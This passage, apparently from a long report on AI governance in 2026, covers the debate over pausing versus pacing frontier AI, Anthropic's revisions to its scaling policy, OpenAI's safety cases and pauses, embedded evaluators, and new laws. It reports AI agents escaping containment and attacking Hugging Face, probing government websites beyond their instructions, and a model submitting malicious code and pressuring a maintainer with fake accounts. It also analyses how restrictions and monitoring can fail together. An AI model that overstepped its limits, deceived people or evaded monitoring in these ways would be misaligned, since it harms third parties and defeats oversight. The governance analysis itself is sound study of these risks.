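| All future generations | 0.1% chance of extinction | 29 years | 7 years | 2.7 years |

Bostrom deliberately counts only existing people and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch would bring, so young people have little to gain from haste for many years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But his comparison with surgery assumes a patient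 who consents. These people have hardly any influence over when a company launches a superintelligence, and some might not consent.

The constant death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. Deaths of 170,000 a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in the model, because most people who have 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. With the lower rate, the worked case gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. That is too long, since the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed death rate.

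Bostrom's own recommendation comes from a more detailed version in which safety improves fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing before full deployment, and warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

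If he is right about when researchers learn most, stopping early wastes time at the stage when research is least productive. But his plan also requires that the finished system do no great harm while people study it, which developers cannot assume after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The turn towards pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. Their reasoning is close to the case for stopping, but they draw a more limited conclusion:

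1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.
2. Society may need to buy time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
3. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together.
4. Therefore the US government should support an international effort to develop those tools.

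The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary. Their position was that the ability to slow down is worth having in either case. One signatory said that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a full stop. He considers it infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. He proposed five principles for legislation:

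- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outside assessors work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit:** companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
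- **Pacing the frontier:** the government can hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Companies already use AI for parts of this work. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Because the principles cover training and internal use, they would apply even to models the public does not know about. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect companies from being sued.

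VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed Burnham's call for a global agreement on human control that day.

### What Anthropic's delay achieved

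Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later models. OpenAI had briefly paused some of its own training earlier in the year.

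The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tried to estimate the effect of such measures. Lifland's median estimate, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of training while continuing its other research.

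Waiting periods should have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate how long such periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines their figures with Lifland's. In all of these estimates, the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress.

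| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

In his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. If a 60-day wait gains 126 days and longer waits gain proportionally more, gaining one year would take a wait of almost six months. Gould and Bostock say the effect is small because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their estimates and Lifland's are not independent, because they come from the same model, and nobody has observed an AI system automating all of AI research. But Gould and Bostock's explanation is plausible whatever the exact figures.

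Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because if Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it even if it hardly changed when the technology arrived. The delay also gave the company six more weeks to work on security and alignment before training began. Lifland's estimate does not measure how much safer that work made the next model.

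Those who want to stop find all this inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls comparing Amodei's September plan to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a better figure than 50. Lifland thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the United States should resume only if negotiation failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

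China poses a difficulty for both sides. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies slowed down for a year or two, they could therefore lose their whole lead. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to chips, but he relies less on an agreement than Lifland does. Without one, he may have to choose between gaining the time he wants and keeping the American lead.

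### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules, but the many businesses that customise small models cannot. For example, a hypothetical $10 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but would cost a company with $10 million all of it.

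How far the charge of self-interest applies depends on the rule and on how legislators define a frontier model. If the law covered only models that cost more than, say, $1 billion to train, a business that customised a small model would not need the audit. That threshold would miss some dangers, because people can also misuse small models that anyone can download and modify. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would most hurt whichever company has the best unreleased model, and that may be Anthropic. A government power to block training is easier to explain that way, because it could keep newcomers from catching up.

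Sacks had made a different criticism in September, when, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Companies don't need permission, as Anthropic's delay showed, but one that slows down alone bears the whole burden, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." VandeHei and Allen add that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

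### The European advisers' statement

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, proposed a different way to choose where to slow down. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, would let lower-risk applications progress faster, but calls for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

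Amodei's principles apply to the few most capable models, whoever uses them, whereas the advisers look at what people do with a system. A hospital could quickly start using a model to draft letters, but the same model would need much more testing before it controlled the hospital's power supply unsupervised, because it would then be both autonomous and dangerous. Reversibility adds a further distinction to the AI Act's levels of risk. Two hiring systems can be equally risky at first, but if one employer keeps its recruiters and the other dismisses them, the second will find it much harder to stop using its system.

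A deployment that meets any one of the three criteria needs the stronger safeguards. Publishing a model's weights is always hard to reverse, so on a literal reading even a modest open model would need them. The advisers' call for proportionate rules suggests that they would not go that far, but the criteria do not specify how dangerous an irreversible step must be.

The statement is non-binding advice. The advisers also want the EU to enforce its existing laws and evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign organisations that develop it. Without independent evaluation, officials would have to rely on a developer's judgement of whether its system was autonomous or easy to withdraw.

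### Which facts would favour each position

The four positions disagree partly about values, such as how much future generations matter, but they also depend on facts that events could supply.

| Position | Facts that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Stop | Developers cannot control their next models, and rivals can verify that each has stopped |
| Proceed | Harms remain small enough to repair afterwards |
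| Build resilience | AI spreads slowly enough for defences to keep up |
| Slow down at chosen points | Extra time makes models much safer, and rivals slow down too |

The events of 2026 strengthened the first half of the case for stopping. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July, and VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest models. Some experts expect worse soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. This is a forecast, and METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low as of July. The other half of the case is still missing, because the United States and China have set up an incident hotline but have no agreement to stop and no way to verify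 one.

These incidents caused repairable harm and involved models with limited capabilities, so they provide little evidence about whether people could repair the harm from stronger models. This weakens the argument that supporters of proceeding can make from the absence of a catastrophe.

The evidence for resilience is mixed. Unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. According to VandeHei and Allen, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and cryptographers formed an emergency group to review it. Defenders therefore had a warning before anyone could use the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But they had that warning partly because Anthropic had not released the models, the kind of restriction Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

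In 2026 a leading company accepted a short delay at its own expense, but this did not show that its rivals would accept a long one. In Bostrom's model, how fast safety improves with time can determine whether to launch at once or wait for years, but there is still no reliable measure of that rate. Anthropic could supply some evidence by publishing how much its security and alignment improved during the six weeks.

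## Turning principles into commitments that bind, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was not obliged to delay its next model, and nobody can make the company publish what it gained from the six weeks. A promise binds a company only if other people can tell when it applies and can do something about a breach. Since 2023, companies and governments have tried to make promises binding through tests that trigger safeguards, written arguments for safety, outside evaluators, unusual forms of ownership and new laws. In 2026, AI systems got past their developers' restrictions several times, which strained most of these measures.

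### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated safety measure, or to stop, if an AI model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. It applies the precautionary principle without relying on forecasts. A developer may not know whether or when its models will be able to help terrorists make biological weapons, but it can decide today what to do if tests show that they can.

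Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. At level 3, for example, Anthropic has to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and make its model weights harder to steal. The following month, the British government recommended the same approach in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The government wanted companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own.

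The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, but the company's leaders, who have the most to gain from a release, decide whether to accept the advice. A committee of the board oversees them.

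OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. But a threshold protects people only if the developer measures a capability before the model uses it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, weeks before the company designated any model Critical.

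### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the passage, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes it as a commitment to pause. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then, and readers can trace the promise through the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

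| Version | Date | Main changes to what Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Still no training or release without adequate safeguards, but a general argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests chosen in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No longer has to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
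| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Duties to pause now depend on what competitors do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may also pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
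| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, see the full risk reports |

Some of these changes were sensible responses to experience, since tests chosen in 2023 could miss dangers that appeared later. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that a few disloyal employees would hardly affect that danger. But it activated its level 3 safeguards the same month, and a company that relaxes a standard just as it has to meet it will have trouble convincing outsiders that it did so for safety reasons.

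Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

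Anthropic also argued that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. It therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry.

What remains of the promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81 times, and not 18. Once Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, it must delay in two situations:

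- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

These conditions leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most dangerous case. They also leave out a model that could help make biological weapons but could not automate research. For all other cases, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its delay of November 2026 was a choice of this kind. Dario Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).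 The announcement followed mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom Anthropic had once counted as its closest allies, and the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic still sometimes pauses, but its promise to do so now covers only a narrow set of cases.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told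 him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now consider the commitments broken, and that some no longer believe any AI company's safety promises.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but the commenter's complaint matters more for governance. If competition in AI resembles Brundage's stag hunt, a company's promise is valuable because it assures rivals that they can safely hold back too. Rivals get little assurance from a promise the company is free to withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome.

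### Safety cases and OpenAI's pauses

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write safety cases for regulators. The method puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does, but the developer has to prove a specific claim that others can examine.

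In September 2026 an OpenAI safety case failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes two assumptions on which it rested. In outline, the argument ran:

1. The model cannot reach the live internet during training.
2. If it does, monitoring will detect this.
3. Therefore the training run is safe enough to continue.

On 20 September an agent bypassed the restrictions and reached a public chatbot, so the first assumption was false. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

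A safety case that relies on two safeguards can be weaker than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's restrictions fail in 1 run in 100, and monitoring misses 1 in 100 of those failures. If the two safeguards fail independently, the model will reach the internet unnoticed in 1 run in 10,000. But a model capable enough to defeat the restrictions may also be good at avoiding detection. If monitoring misses half of the failures, the figure rises to 1 run in 200. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the safeguards will not fail together, which is hard to get for a model that behaves in ways nobody has seen before.

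OpenAI seems aware of the difficulty. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new complications at each level of capability make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. Even an imperfect safety case is useful, since writing down its assumptions allowed OpenAI to see which one had failed.

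The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The company explained the earlier slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), citing the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. It halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its models' network access (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also moved resources to safety work (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

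Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that by late September OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The agencies found no sign that the agents had obtained non-public information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had more safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. The pause ended on 1 October.

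OpenAI published a fuller set of rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They cover research, use by its own staff, and release, and require a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

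The 35-second limit is unusually precise, so an outside inspector could easily test it. But in the formula for the cost of a mistaken decision, it reduces only the time people take to apply a remedy. They may still take hours or weeks to discover the problem.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which suggests that nobody had fully understood the danger before. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Matthias and his critics had the same dispute over foresight about learning machines. OpenAI may not have predicted this particular attack, but the agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so it was conceivable that they would try to break into something.

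In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported no resulting harm. The model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off, so the test provides little evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

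### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have much of the access that a company's employees have. They are meant to prevent the dogmatism that Collingridge saw in experts whose work no independent person checked. They also allow someone other than the company's managers to answer the public's questions.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave such access to six people from METR. *An update on independent evaluators*, its announcement, compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI's procedures cover conflicts of interest, disputes and private discussions with employees. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently,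 although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with banks leaves out the examiners' power. A bank must admit its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish criticism. An evaluator that depends on continued access also has a reason to be tactful. OpenAI's choice of Transluce is weak evidence against this worry, because Condon reports that Transluce had publicly said in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this claim.

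METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows what evaluators can learn from evidence that the public doesn't see. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but only as a best guess, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

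Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in two cases. The first is when a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may stay private. In both cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report before the reviewers receive it, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it is working towards having reviews finished before the board considers a report, and that it may later require this.

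Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals discouraged open disagreement about safety.

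Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the messages are confidential. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company has to protect secrets such as the details of its security, and an evaluator may need to know those details. Clear rules about what employees may tell an embedded evaluator would help, particularly if the company could not change or interpret them on its own.

### Ownership structures

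Under the common good principle, companies should develop superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to build a similar aim into their ownership, so that people without a financial interest would have some control.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, own no shares in Anthropic but can elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on its risk reports. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report. This is a useful check on the argument Anthropic used to weaken its promise to pause. But the board need only consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders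 could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has had many more shareholders since 19 November 2026, when it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an early if-then commitment. OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, is safety-conscious, and comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. No outsider decides whether a rival meets these conditions, and OpenAI doesn't have to explain itself to anyone if it keeps competing.

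The limits of formal control became obvious in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and the board could not run the company without them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had agreed to go.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its non-profit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove directors. A safety committee can stop a release, and on safety matters the directors must consider only the mission. OpenAI agreed these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so public officials can hold it to them. This is the main advance on the charter, which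 only OpenAI could interpret.

### Duties in law

Two sets of rules turn parts of the companies' frameworks into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable managers, but it does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

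SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. The company still chooses most of what it promises there, and may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe.

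The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act duties it explains are compulsory. Signatories with the most powerful models must assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, they must reduce the risk before going ahead, which can mean delaying or withdrawing the model. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

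The companies responded by writing separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with SB 53 and the EU code, and keeps its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Separating the documents lets a company promise more than the law requires without being sued for falling short, but it also means that the promises the public hears most about may be the hardest to enforce.

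### How governments used their powers in 2026

The European Commission has begun to test the legal duties. In November it reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that its AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. An independent panel of scientists helped write the questions. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).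 If they are right, the law has a gap at the stage where the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

The United States has relied on less formal pressure. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

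The arrangement has force because a company that has seen a rival lose two products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate. It does much worse on procedure by Lazar's standards. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Companies and citizens therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass, or whether officials treat all developers alike. President Trump has also ruled out a general slowdown, saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

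The most recent international text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists as signatories the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Hugging Face also signed, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked the company. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

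The companies promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use, a stage that many earlier texts did not cover. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker. It applies "where appropriate" and must be consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could keep it without changing anything. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, but they only "recognize the need" for clear laws on compensation for large-scale damage.

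### When warnings become routine

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, doubt that more procedures will make AI companies safe. They take their title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights. Without anyone having to be reckless, the damage came to seem more acceptable each time the shuttle returned safely, and when engineers warned against launching in cold weather, managers expected them to prove that it was unsafe.

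Barkett and colleagues find four causes in Challenger, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners:

- **Production pressure:** people who want to wait must prove that there is a danger.
- **False assurance:** people treat the lack of a disaster so far as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them.
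- **Weakened oversight:** regulators come to rely on the companies they are supposed to check.

Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI development, and consider the last one the most advanced. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff who can stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and outside investigators who do not depend on the companies for access or money.

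Barkett and colleagues accept that their three cases, which all ended in disaster, show how organisations can drift towards failure but not how often they do. OpenAI's pauses also fit the theory poorly, because a company that had learned to ignore warnings would probably not have stopped its largest training run. But OpenAI expects more pauses. On this theory, if each one ends without a disaster, its staff may come to see escapes from containment as a normal part of training.

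Comparisons between companies give a less detailed warning. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers its plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so companies may think its standards are too strict. The grades also predate the incidents of 2026. METR, which is not part of that campaign, reached a related conclusion in its October review, which credited the models' limited capabilities more than Anthropic's safeguards.

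### Do voluntary promises survive competition?

The history of Anthropic's promise supports a general objection to voluntary commitments, that companies make them when they require little sacrifice and drop them when a rival could gain from the delay. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation when it gave up the unconditional pause, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

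Amodei replies that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who join because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for visible practices, such as admitting outside evaluators, which OpenAI did a month after Anthropic. It should work less well for a clause on page 17 of a policy, because few job applicants will notice when it changes.

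A stronger reply is that voluntary promises help lawmakers write binding rules later. Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim, says such policies helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code, and all three clearly resemble them. Legislators in 2023 had no tested method for regulating dangers that did not yet exist. The companies' frameworks gave them thresholds, risk assessments and incident reports to work with, and showed that a large developer could use these and stay in business.

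Laws differ in how much of the earlier voluntary commitments they kept. California adopted the duty to have a framework and follow it, but did not require any company to promise a pause. The EU code requires signatories to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but signatories largely decide for themselves what counts as unacceptable. Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block training, which would restore something like the 2023 promise and apply it to his rivals too. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI also calls for international rules on when development should slow down or stop, and plans to build voluntary standards with or without government support.

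The reply therefore works only if legislation follows. Mittelstadt reported the charge that companies publish ethical principles to delay regulation, and a voluntary framework can have the same effect if legislators think the problem is already under control. Anthropic's experience suggests another danger, because the company weakened its promise before any American law had taken over the task, while the public still had to rely on voluntary restraint.

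### Five commitments compared

The table applies the five questions for a commitment to the most important promises and duties in force in December 2026.

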